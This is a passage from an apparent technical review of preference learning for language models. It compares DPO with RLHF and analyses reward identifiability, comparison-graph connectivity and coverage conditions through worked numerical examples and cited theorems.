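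Experiments most obviously violate the assumption of exact optimisation. In a sentiment task where the true reward was known, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Missing preference data can't explain that result, since PPO needed none when it had the true reward. Ahmadian and colleagues replaced PPO with RLOO and found the opposite ranking, with RLOO outperforming DPO. Comparing DPO with PPO is therefore partly a comparison of optimisers, and is weak evidence about whether preference data are better used in one stage or two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that which approach is better depends on how expressive the models are, what data are available and how badly the assumptions fail.

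### Where each method gets its responses

DPO doesn't need to generate text during training. For each record, the code computes the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to two stored responses, then calculates the loss from them. DPO needs two models in memory, or only one if the developer computes the reference probabilities in advance. PPO needs up to four: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic.

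Reinforcement learning fits a reward model to the same preference data as DPO, then samples new responses from the policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the need for these samples to the reverse KL penalty, because measuring or reducing it requires samples from the current policy. If the policy starts to write a strange response that no labeller saw, reinforcement learning will sometimes sample it, score it and apply the KL penalty to it. The DPO loss contains no term for that response, so its probability can change only because probabilities sum to one and responses share parameters.

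Sampling also lets reinforcement learning use prompts that have no labels. Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts and ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the responses to the unlabelled prompts, which helps only to the extent that it generalises to them from the labelled ones.

New samples from the policy add no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues make this point with the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about their source. A reward model fitted to comparisons of A with B also assigns a score to C, but that score comes from the model's architecture and its other training, however many times the policy generates C.

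In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tested whether collecting new labels during training improves the policy. In the offline version, labellers judged only samples from the original model. In the online version, the team kept collecting labels on the policy's current output and refitted the reward model as training went on. The two versions did about equally well at continuing text in a given style. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time, and the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

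## What pairwise comparisons identify

Suppose a developer has unlimited Bradley-Terry labels on some pairs of responses to a prompt and none on the others. The labels give the exact reward difference for every compared pair. Whether they also determine the optimal policy $\pi^*$ depends on which responses the comparisons connect, directly or through other responses, and on what the developer assumes about responses they don't connect.

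### Reward shifts that leave the policy unchanged

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r(x,y)-r'(x,y)=c(x)$. They prove that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities, since $c(x)$ cancels, and the same optimal policy, since adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies both $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ and its normaliser $Z(x)$ by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$.

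So no number of comparisons could show whether answers about the sky earn more reward in general than answers about tax, and the policy doesn't depend on whether they do. Rafailov and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, each class of equivalent rewards contains one that DPO can represent, namely the one for which $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)=1$.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general test for whether this kind of ambiguity does any harm. It treats a data source as a function $f$ from rewards to data, and an application as a function $g$ from rewards to whatever the developer wants to compute. The data are sufficient if $f(r)=f(r')$ always implies $g(r)=g(r')$. When labellers compare every pair, the data determine the reward up to a shift that depends only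 on the prompt. Such a shift does not change $\pi^*$, so the data are sufficient for computing it.

A prompt-only shift is also the only change to the reward on the reference's support that leaves $\pi^*$ the same, since $r=\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\ln Z$. The labels therefore determine $\pi^*$ only if they determine every reward difference between responses to the same prompt that the reference can produce. A developer who wanted only the single best response would just need to know which one has the highest reward. But the KL-regularised policy gives every response that the reference can produce some probability, so it also depends on the reward differences among mediocre responses.

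### The graph condition

When the policy can set the probability of each response separately, unlimited Bradley-Terry labels identify $\pi^*$ if and only if the comparison graph for each prompt connects all the responses in the reference policy's support.

If a path of comparisons joins two responses, adding up the differences along the path gives the difference between them. If no path joins them, they lie in separate components of the graph, which are connected groups of responses with no comparisons between groups. Adding 5 to every reward in one component then changes no compared difference, but it does change $\pi^*$. In general, two rewards that agree on every compared difference can differ only by a constant on each component, a fact that *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses as a step in a proof. Adding the same constant to every component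 is a prompt-only shift and leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged, so with $K$ components, $K-1$ numbers that affect the policy remain unidentified.

Linking $m$ responses takes only $m-1$ comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank nine responses and trained on all 36 pairs, though eight well-chosen pairs would be enough in principle. The other 28 reduce estimation error and provide a check on the Bradley-Terry model, which requires the differences around any closed loop of comparisons to add up to zero.

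The labels identify the size of the reward differences only because the model fixes how noisy labellers are. If the scale of the noise were unknown, doubling both the rewards and the noise would leave every label probability unchanged. It would still change $\pi^*$, because doubling the rewards has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* considers a model in which each pair has a known margin and all of a prompt's comparisons share an unknown scale. In that model, a closed loop of comparisons determines the scale if the margins around the loop don't cancel.

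At this stage, it doesn't matter how often each comparison appears, as long as none of the necessary links has frequency zero. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) draw both responses in a pair independently from one distribution. To avoid what they call degenerate identifiability issues, they assume that this distribution gives every response a positive probability, so every pair eventually appears. They note that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy for some objectives is the same whichever such distribution the developer uses.

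Real preference data never satisfy the graph condition, because a language model gives some probability to almost any string of tokens, while a typical dataset has only one compared pair per prompt. Preference training must therefore rely on something besides the comparison graph. A small example where the condition fails shows what else is needed.

### Four responses and two comparisons

Suppose a reference policy gives each of four responses, a, b, c and d, a probability of 0.25, and $\beta=1$. Labellers compare only a with b and c with d. In each pair, they prefer the first response 75% of the time.

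The DPO loss on these labels is lowest, at 0.562, when the policy produces a three times as often as b, and c three times as often as d. Every policy proportional to $(3,\,1,\,3k,\,k)$ with $k>0$ meets this condition, where $k$ is the probability of c and d together divided by the probability of a and b together. The labels don't constrain $k$, so $k=100$ fits exactly as well as $k=0.01$.

Training still ends at a particular policy. Suppose each response has its own logit, all four logits start at zero, and the developer runs gradient descent. Each comparison of a and b changes their logits by equal and opposite amounts, so the two always sum to zero. The same is true of c and d. The logits of a and c end at $\tfrac12\ln 3$ and those of b and d at $-\tfrac12\ln 3$, which gives $(3,1,3,1)/8$, or $k=1$.

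Now suppose we fix the logits of b and c at zero and train only those of a and d. Gradient descent raises a's logit by $\ln 3$ and lowers d's by $\ln 3$, so the policy becomes $(9,3,3,1)/16$, with $k=1/3$. Fixing the logits of a and d instead gives $(3,1,9,3)/16$, with $k=3$. All three runs start at the reference, use the same labels and reach the same loss, so the differences in $k$ come entirely from the parameterisation.

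A reward model has the same gap. The rewards $(\ln 3,\,0,\,\ln 3+s,\,s)$ fit the labels for any $s$, and KL-regularised reinforcement learning then produces $k=e^s$. Shifting the rewards to average zero for each prompt doesn't determine $s$, because this removes only one constant and each of the two components has its own.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for DPO. Given any policy that minimises the loss, we can construct other minimisers by multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor and spreading the remaining probability in any way over the responses outside the data. The paper contrasts DPO's many solutions with the narrower solution set of the RLHF objective, but that objective contains the true reward, which is unknown in practice.

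The lemma treats the responses in the data as a single block, but a chain of comparisons has to link each response to the others. In the four-response example, all the responses are in the data and $k$ is still free because no such chain connects all four.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a gradient step leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the data. With a softmax, this is true of the logit but only roughly true of the probability. If the example had a fifth response that nobody compared, and the reference were uniform over all five, the fifth response's logit would stay at zero, but its probability would fall from 0.2 to 0.178 because the exponentials of the other four logits would have a larger sum.

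If labellers now compare c with b and prefer c 90% of the time, the odds are nine to one, so $3k=9$, $k=3$, and the optimal policy is $(3,1,9,3)/16$. Comparing a with c, a with d, or b with d would also have determined $k$. This is a simple instance of a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that combining two data sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either leaves alone if neither is at least as informative as the other.

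The regret identity gives the cost of stopping at two comparisons:

| Policy | a | b | c | d | DPO loss on a–b and c–d | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| k = 1/3 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.063 | 0.562 | 0.549 |
| k = 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.562 | 0.144 |
| k = 3 (optimal) | 0.188 | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.562 | 0 |

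If $k$ stays at 1, the two comparisons remove half of the untrained reference's regret, leaving $\tfrac12\ln(4/3)$, about 0.144. With $k=1/3$, the policy fits the labels perfectly but is much worse than the untrained reference.

### How shared parameters link responses

A real model shares parameters across responses instead of having a separate logit for each one, so training on a comparison of *a* with *b* can also change the probability ratio of *c* to *b*.

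Suppose the reward is $w$ times a single feature, a measurable property of the response, which is 1 for a, 0 for b, 2 for c and 1 for d. The labels on a and b alone give $w=\ln 3$. The policy is then proportional to 3 raised to the power of the feature, or $(3,1,9,3)$. The developer therefore gets the right $k$ even though no one compared c with b.

Suppose instead that the developer had used a feature with values 2, 1, 1 and 0. With $w=\ln 3$ again, this feature fits both compared pairs perfectly, but it gives the bad policy in the table, $(9,3,3,1)/16$. More labels on those two pairs could not reveal the mistake. Comparing c with b would reveal it, because c should win 90% of the time under the correct feature and 50% under the wrong one.

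With several features, the reward is $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features and $w$ is a vector of weights. A compared pair identifies only $w\cdot(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2))$. The compared pairs identify $\pi^*$ only if their feature differences span all the feature differences among responses in the reference policy's support.

Suppose a and b came from one model and c and d from another, and one feature records which model wrote the response. Neither compared pair differs in that feature, so its weight could be anything, and $k$ is again undetermined. But the weights apply to every prompt, so comparisons between the two models' answers to other prompts would identify that weight, and with it $k$. A dataset with one pair per prompt is usable only because of this pooling across prompts. Pooling doesn't help if a feature never differs within a pair. For example, if the two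 responses in a pair always have the same length, the labels cannot identify how much labellers value length.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, extend the condition to policies whose logits are a smooth function of parameters $\theta$. For each pair $e$, they take the gradient $g(e;\theta)$ of the implicit reward difference, which measures how the prediction for that pair responds to small changes in the parameters. If a direction $v$ has $v\cdot g(e;\theta)=0$ for every compared pair, moving the parameters a little way along $v$ changes no prediction that the labels could contradict. Their identifiable subspace is the span of these gradients at the optimum over all the pairs that labellers could have compared. To guarantee learning, they require the matrix

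$$\Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\big[g(e;\theta)\,g(e;\theta)^\top\big]$$

to be positive in every direction of that subspace, where $D$ is the distribution of pairs that labellers actually see. With linear features, $g$ is $\beta$ times the feature difference. With one parameter per response, it is $\beta$ for one response, $-\beta$ for the other and zero elsewhere, and the requirement becomes the graph condition.

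Han and colleagues point out that comparing near-duplicates contributes very little because their gradients almost cancel. They also assume that some parameter setting reproduces $\pi^*$ exactly, but acknowledge that this may hold only approximately for large language models.

Kim and colleagues found direct evidence that parameters spread the effect of a comparison to responses outside it. After one gradient step on a single preference record, the probability of the preferred response rose, that of the rejected response fell, and those of unrelated responses barely changed. But a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the data. A developer probably wants that in this case, but it is an extrapolation, and its quality depends on how well the model represents which responses are alike.

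### Degrees of connectivity

With limited labels, the precision of the estimates also depends on how strongly the comparisons link the responses. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels for the four responses and uses 1% of them to compare c with b, dividing the rest equally between the other two pairs. The difference within each of those two pairs has a standard error of about 0.03. The difference between c and b is estimated from only 100 labels and has a standard error of 0.33, so the data are compatible with any $k$ from about 1.6 to 5.8.

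The usual measure of this weakness comes from the graph Laplacian, a matrix $L$ defined by

$$r^\top L\,r=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(r_i-r_j)^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that pair response $i$ with response $j$. The second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$, $\lambda_2$, is called the Fiedler value or algebraic connectivity. It is the smallest value that the sum can take for rewards that average zero and whose squares add up to one. If the graph has separate components, giving each a constant reward makes the sum zero, so $\lambda_2=0$.

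| Comparisons among four responses | Fiedler value | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| a–b and c–d only | 0 | no path between the pairs |
| Chain a–b–c–d, 1% of labels on b–c | 0.010 | 3 |
| Chain a–b–c–d, equal shares | 0.195 | 3 |
| One response against each of the others, equal shares | 0.333 | 2 |
| All six pairs, equal shares | 0.667 | 1 |

Errors also build up along paths. If each of the three links between a and d is off by up to 0.1, the difference between a and d can be off by 0.3. Yang and colleagues bound the policy's error on each compared pair without needing a connected graph, but they need one to extend the bound to the probabilities of individual responses. That extended bound gets worse as the longest path in the graph grows.

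*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, by Rattana Pukdee, Maria-Florina Balcan and Pradeep Ravikumar, generalises the Fiedler value to any class $\mathcal H$ of reward functions. Its connectivity degree is

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q(f-g)}$$

where $\Delta f$ is the reward difference that $f$ assigns to a pair, and $Q$ is the distribution of responses on which the developer will use the reward. The numerator measures how much two candidate rewards disagree about the compared pairs. The denominator measures how much they disagree about the responses in $Q$, ignoring prompt-only shifts. A degree near zero means that two rewards in the class can look almost the same on the data and be far apart in use. With a separate reward for each of $m$ responses and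 a uniform $Q$, the degree is $m\lambda_2$. With linear features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the spread of feature differences in the data with the spread of features under $Q$.

Pukdee and colleagues then bound the error of a reward $\hat r$ fitted to $n$ labels. If the true reward $r^*$ is in the class, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

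$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[(\Delta \hat r-\Delta r^*)^2\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}\,c_B}\left(\hat{\mathfrak R}+M_B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

$\hat{\mathfrak R}$ measures how flexible the class is, and $c_B$ and $M_B$ depend on the largest reward $B$ that the class allows. Halving the connectivity doubles the bound. The bound also weakens as $B$ grows, because $c_B$ falls from 0.105 at $B=1$ to 0.0025 at $B=3$. When labellers almost always agree, many labels are needed to distinguish a large reward difference from a very large one.

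The bound is loose in its dependence on the number of labels. Its last term falls as $1/\sqrt n$, whereas the squared standard error in the four-response example falls as $1/n$. Han and colleagues prove a $1/n$ rate for the regret of DPO, under stronger assumptions and for large enough $n$.

A second theorem by Pukdee and colleagues concerns how often the fitted reward orders two responses correctly. The order is correct whenever the error in the reward difference is smaller than the true difference, so accuracy depends on the size of the true differences as well as on connectivity. They tested both factors on synthetic data, with 16 items that served as prompts and responses and a small neural network that defined the true reward. Spacing the rewards evenly without changing their order made learning much faster when labels were scarce, but the advantage shrank as labels accumulated.

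For the connectivity test, they kept the same true reward and changed which responses appeared in the pairs. They drew rejected responses with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha r^*)$ and varied $\alpha$ from −16 to 16. Strongly negative values give rejected responses with low rewards (easy negatives), and strongly positive values give ones with high rewards (hard negatives). Both extremes produced low connectivity and poor accuracy. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, which makes sense because the degree of connectivity describes the worst pair of rewards in the class, and that pair may not include the true reward.

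This experiment shows that concentrating comparisons in one part of the response space hurts, even when all the labels are correct. It isn't much of a guide to the ordinary practice of pairing an excellent answer with a bad one. For the Bradley-Terry model to hold with the same reward throughout, the preferred responses had to have probability proportional to $\exp((\alpha+1)r^*)$. At $\alpha=-16$, the preferred responses therefore had low rewards too, and nearly all the comparisons were among the worst items.

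Pukdee and colleagues also chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity. This improved accuracy when the true differences were large, but not when they were small relative to estimation error. The procedure requires the true reward, which the developer is trying to learn, so developers can't yet use it to choose pairs.

Common ways of choosing pairs can reduce connectivity. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) applies the same measure to data in which the preferred response is the best of $N$ samples. If the rejected response is an independent sample, the comparison graph approaches a star as $N$ grows, with every other response linked to the best one at its centre. If the developer pairs the best with the worst, the graph shrinks towards a single edge, and the model has to extrapolate to every response in between.

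Connectivity also affects training speed. *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* proves that gradient descent on the DPO loss shrinks the error by at least a constant factor per step when the rewards are linear in the model's representations of prompts and responses. The factor depends on the algebraic connectivity, the largest number of comparisons for any one response, and how evenly the prompt representations are spread. The learned reward differences also converge to the true ones.

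The four-response chain shows how weak connectivity slows training. Near the optimum, with one logit per response, the step size can't be much larger than the inverse of the loss's greatest curvature, and progress in the flattest direction is proportional to the smallest curvature. The error in that direction halves about every 4.5 steps when the three links have equal shares of the labels, but about every 144 steps when the link between b and c has 1% of them. In the second case, the ratio between the two groups is the last to converge, so a developer who stops early will get a policy with $k$ still close to its starting value of 1, even though the labels identify $k=3$.

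### Other uses of the same reward

A reward that is sufficient for computing $\pi^*$ may not be sufficient for other uses. For example, a developer might want to discard every training example that scores below some threshold. A single threshold compares responses to different prompts, so the prompt-only shift affects which examples are discarded, and comparisons within each prompt can't identify that shift.

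Skalse and colleagues work out such cases for environments with many steps, where each step has a reward and the value of a sequence is the discounted sum of its rewards. For text, each step is a token. If labellers could compare arbitrary fragments, including single steps, their choices would determine the reward of every possible step. Labels on whole responses identify only the total reward, not how it is divided among tokens. If we assign a number to every partial text and add to each token's reward the change in that number when the token is appended, then without discounting the additions cancel over a complete response, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. This doesn't affect $\pi^*$, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to use the reward to locate the faulty line in a proof.

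They also prove that Bradley-Terry noise makes comparisons more informative. A labeller who always picks the better response reveals only the order, while one who errs more often on close pairs also reveals the size of the difference. If labellers had been unanimous on every pair in the four-response example, the three comparisons would have shown only that a beats b, c beats d and c beats b. They would not have determined any probability in $\pi^*$, even though the graph is connected.

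Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study leave only harmless ambiguity if the aim is to find an ordinary reward-maximising policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are the notable exception. Less of the ambiguity is harmless for policies that also maximise entropy, which are the policies in their catalogue most similar to $\pi^*$. For example, doubling every reward does not change the reward-maximising policy but does change the entropy-maximising one.

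Their strongest negative result concerns using a learned reward in a new environment. Suppose a chatbot's reward depends on how the user replies, and the data reveal only the average reward of each answer over the users in training. A learning method could raise the reward for grateful replies and lower it for annoyed ones without changing that average, but the average would change with a different mix of users. They prove that, with such data, the learned reward could take any value wherever the two environments behave differently. The result applies to expert demonstrations, which reveal nothing about the reward beyond what the expert's policy implies.

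Comparisons of complete conversations are less vulnerable, because labellers see the replies. They still do not determine the reward for anything that could not happen during training. Changing the reference policy creates the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If the new reference can produce a response that the old one couldn't, labels that identified the old $\pi^*$ do not determine the new $\pi^*$ until someone compares that response with another, or the developer relies on the features to infer its reward.

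## How much of the response space the data must cover

With unlimited labels, a connected comparison graph is enough to identify the optimal policy. A finite number of labels allows only estimates of the rewards, and these are most accurate for responses that are common in the data. A trained policy produces a different mix of responses, so a reward error that is small on average over the data can be large on average over the policy's responses. Coverage measures how much larger it can be. In 2024 Song and colleagues used it to argue that DPO needs data with broader coverage than reinforcement learning does. Their conclusion depends heavily on an assumption about reward models.

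### Global and local coverage

Suppose the reference policy generates both responses in every pair, as in the usual DPO setup. An error in the reward of a response $y$ then has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ in the data and weight $\pi(y\mid x)$ when the trained policy is in use. The ratio of the two is the factor by which the error gains importance. Global coverage is a limit on this ratio that holds for every possible policy:

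$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for all }\pi$$

One possible policy always writes the reference's rarest response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is one divided by the reference's probability for that response. In the sky example, the reference policy was (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so $C_{\text{glo}}=1/0.2=5$. If the reference gives some response a probability of zero, no finite $C_{\text{glo}}$ exists and global coverage fails.

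Local coverage sets a limit only for policies near the reference:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\varepsilon}\quad\text{for all }\pi\text{ with }\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The optimal sky policy with $\beta=1$ has a KL divergence of 0.161. Of all the policies within that distance, the one with the largest ratio gives C a probability of about 0.452, up from 0.2. The local constant is therefore about 2.26, less than half the global one. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) adopts the same local condition and adds a version with the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction.

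### A policy that fits the data and leaves the support

Song and colleagues construct an example with three responses to show what can happen to DPO without global coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the true rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are $\ln 3$ and 0, and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy is (0.75, 0.25, 0).

Suppose a policy's implicit rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both 0.1 too low, after we add the constant $\beta\ln Z$ to put them on the scale of the true rewards. Both probabilities are then $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, times their optimal values. The remaining 9.5% must go to $y_3$, so the policy is (0.679, 0.226, 0.095). The mean squared reward error on responses from the reference is only 0.01. But the KL divergence is infinite, because the policy gives $y_3$ positive probability and the reference gives it none, and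 so $J=-\infty$. A smaller reward error would put less probability on $y_3$, but any positive amount still makes $J=-\infty$.

The construction gives DPO more accuracy than labels can provide. Labels determine only the difference between the two rewards, and this policy gets that difference exactly right by writing $y_1$ three times as often as $y_2$. Its DPO loss is the lowest possible, but a policy that writes $y_3$ 99% of the time has the same loss. For IPO, Song and colleagues find minimisers with $J=-\infty$ even when they assume unlimited data and exact minimisation of the loss. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a similar counterexample in which $y_3$ is much worse than the other two responses but receives most of the probability, even though the data come from the starting model and contain no sampling error.

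Labellers have compared the only two responses that the reference can produce, so the labels identify $\pi^*$. But the DPO loss also has other minimisers, because it contains no term for $y_3$. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning rules those policies out.

An earlier counterexample, by Shusheng Xu and colleagues, required arbitrarily large reward errors and labellers who never disagreed about a pair. Song and colleagues' counterexample requires neither, so it is harder to dismiss as an artefact of extreme rewards.

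### The bounds for DPO and reinforcement learning

Global coverage is also sufficient for a guarantee. Let $e(y)=r^*(y)-\hat r(y)$ be the error in the learned reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that is optimal for $\hat r$. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the learned reward, it can lose under the true reward only through the errors:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[e(y_1)-e(y_2)\big]$$

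An average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square. The next step replaces the two policies with the reference, which generated the data. Each replacement costs a factor of at most $C_{\text{glo}}$ inside the square root, so

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\le C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(e(y_1)-e(y_2))^2\big]}$$

With several prompts, the expectations also average over $x$. Only differences between errors appear, so a prompt-only shift in the reward does no harm.

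The bound can be very loose. Suppose that in the sky example the learned reward is 0.1 too high for C and correct for A and B. The root mean square error in the reward differences is 0.057, and the bound is five times that, or 0.28. The untrained reference had a regret of 0.157, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training helped. The actual regret is 0.0012. Near the optimum, regret grows roughly with the square of the reward error, while the bound grows in proportion to the error. When the coverage constant is large, the theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee, but the policy may still be good.

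For reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues assume that every reward model in the class gives scores between $-R'$ and $R'$. The optimal policy for such a model satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}-\ln Z(x)\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

because $\hat r/\beta$ is at most $R'/\beta$ and $\ln Z$ is at least $-R'/\beta$. The KL divergence is an average of these log-ratios, so it is at most $2R'/\beta$ too. The policy therefore stays within a known distance of the reference, as does $\pi^*$ if the true reward has the same limits. Repeating the argument for DPO with the local constant gives

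$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\le O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}\big),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the data. The local constant is never larger than the global one, so the guarantee for reinforcement learning is never worse than the guarantee for DPO. In the three-response case it is much better, since the reinforcement-learning policy gives $y_3$ a probability of zero.

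### How much work the bounded reward does

Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also make reinforcement learning fail if the learned reward of $y_3$ could go to infinity, but they consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise reward-model scores. DPO's implicit reward, however, is a log-ratio of probabilities, and no natural choice of policy class bounds it for every response.

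The effect of the limit is easiest to see when the reference gives every response some probability. Suppose all responses have a true reward of zero and $\beta=1$, so the reference is already optimal. A learned reward is correct everywhere except on one strange response, which has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and a learned reward of 10. The mean squared error is $10^2/10{,}000=0.01$, the same as before. But the optimal policy for this reward multiplies that response's relative weight by $e^{10}$ and produces it 69% of the time. Among 10,000 pairs sampled from the reference, the response would appear about twice, so the data would do little to correct the error. Song and colleagues use a similar case to prove that a DPO policy can be accurate on the data while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is arbitrarily large.

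Clipping the learned reward at 1 reduces the strange response's share to about 0.03%. This benefit comes from the clipping, since a reward model without it could make the same mistake, and reinforcement learning would then find the same bad policy. Song and colleagues prove that the local bound, which is the better guarantee, also holds for DPO if we first discard every policy whose KL divergence exceeds $2R'/\beta$. This fits with the theorem by Swamy and colleagues that both methods have the same optima, whatever the coverage, when the reward models and the policies represent the same rewards. Song and colleagues find a separation between the methods because they let the reward models and the policies represent different rewards.

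A second difficulty is that global coverage always holds with some finite constant, because a language model's softmax gives every string a positive probability. But the constant is at least the number of possible responses, since the least likely response can have at most an average share of the probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 53 tokens, there are about $10^{249}$ possible responses. In the three-response construction, replacing the reference's zero with $10^{-249}$ turns the infinite KL divergence into one of about 54, so the policy is still bad but its value is finite and negative.

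The local constant is hardly any smaller. A policy within a KL divergence of 10 from the reference can give this rarest response a probability of about 1.8%, which makes the ratio about $10^{247}$. Song and colleagues note that a limit on KL divergence permits exponentially large ratios, so they separately assume that the local constant is reasonably small. That assumption is doubtful for a language model.

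Their proof contains a better bound than the one they use. It limits the log-ratio for every response, so the ratio is at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$, however many responses there are. If $2R'/\beta=10$, that is about 22,000. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives the corresponding limit for the optimal policy, $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound on the ratio supports the separation more convincingly than local coverage does, and it needs no coverage assumption when the data come from the reference. It still requires the reinforcement-learning stage to find the exact optimum for its reward model. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, a typical value for DPO, the limit is $e^{40}$, or more than $10^{17}$, so neither method has a useful worst-case guarantee at that setting.

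### Xiong and colleagues' condition

Xiong and colleagues arrive at what looks like a much weaker requirement for DPO. They assume unlimited labels on pairs from some data-collecting policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, and conclude that DPO converges to $\pi^*$ if, for every prompt,

$$\sup_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{off}}(y\mid x)}<\infty$$

The condition concerns only the optimal policy. The size of the ratio doesn't matter because, with unlimited labels, there is no error for it to multiply. The reasoning is that DPO reproduces the ratios between the probabilities that $\pi^*$ assigns to the responses $\pi_{\text{off}}$ can generate. If $\pi^*$ can also generate a response that $\pi_{\text{off}}$ never does, the loss doesn't determine that response's probability.

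The three-response case satisfies this condition, since the data come from the reference and the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. Xiong and colleagues avoid the bad policy only because they consider policies with the same support as the reference, which excludes $y_3$. They therefore agree with Song and colleagues about what the labels determine, but differ over whether to assume that a DPO policy stays within the reference's support.

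A language model used as the reference can produce every string, so restricting the support excludes nothing. $\pi^*$ can also produce every string, so the condition requires the same of $\pi_{\text{off}}$. Data sampled from the reference meet this requirement, but data from a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens don't. Any finite dataset also fails if we take its empirical distribution as $\pi_{\text{off}}$.

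With limited data, coverage of the optimal policy alone can be enough if the learner is pessimistic, meaning it lowers its reward estimates where the data provide little information. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes such coverage as necessary and sufficient when the data contain numerical rewards. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) finds that a pessimistic method can learn from reference-policy data without a separate coverage assumption.

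### Whether DPO training reaches the bad policy

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO could output the policy in the three-response construction. Song and colleagues define the set of DPO policies by their accuracy on the data and prove that the set contains a bad policy, but they don't show that a training run would produce it.

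The objection is right if taken literally. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that if the reference gives a response zero probability and the response is absent from the data, DPO leaves its probability at zero. The theorem was proved in response to a counterexample by Xu and colleagues, but it also applies to $y_3$, which meets both conditions. In a softmax, zero probability corresponds to a logit of minus infinity, which no finite number of gradient steps will change.

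Suppose instead that $y_3$ has a tiny positive probability. If each response has its own logit, gradient descent still can't do much harm. Let the reference give $y_1$ a probability of 0.1 and $y_2$ almost all the rest, and let labellers prefer $y_1$ 75% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the unnormalised weight of $y_1$ by $\sqrt 3$ and divides that of $y_2$ by $\sqrt 3$. The total weight falls to 0.69, so the probability of $y_3$ rises by 44%, for example from 1 in a million to about 1.44 in a million.

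Real models share parameters across responses, so training on $y_1$ and $y_2$ could raise the probability of $y_3$ much further. Neither the counterexample nor the reply covers this case. Shared parameters can also make such an increase desirable. Song and colleagues give an example in which DPO correctly favours the best response even though it never appears in the data.

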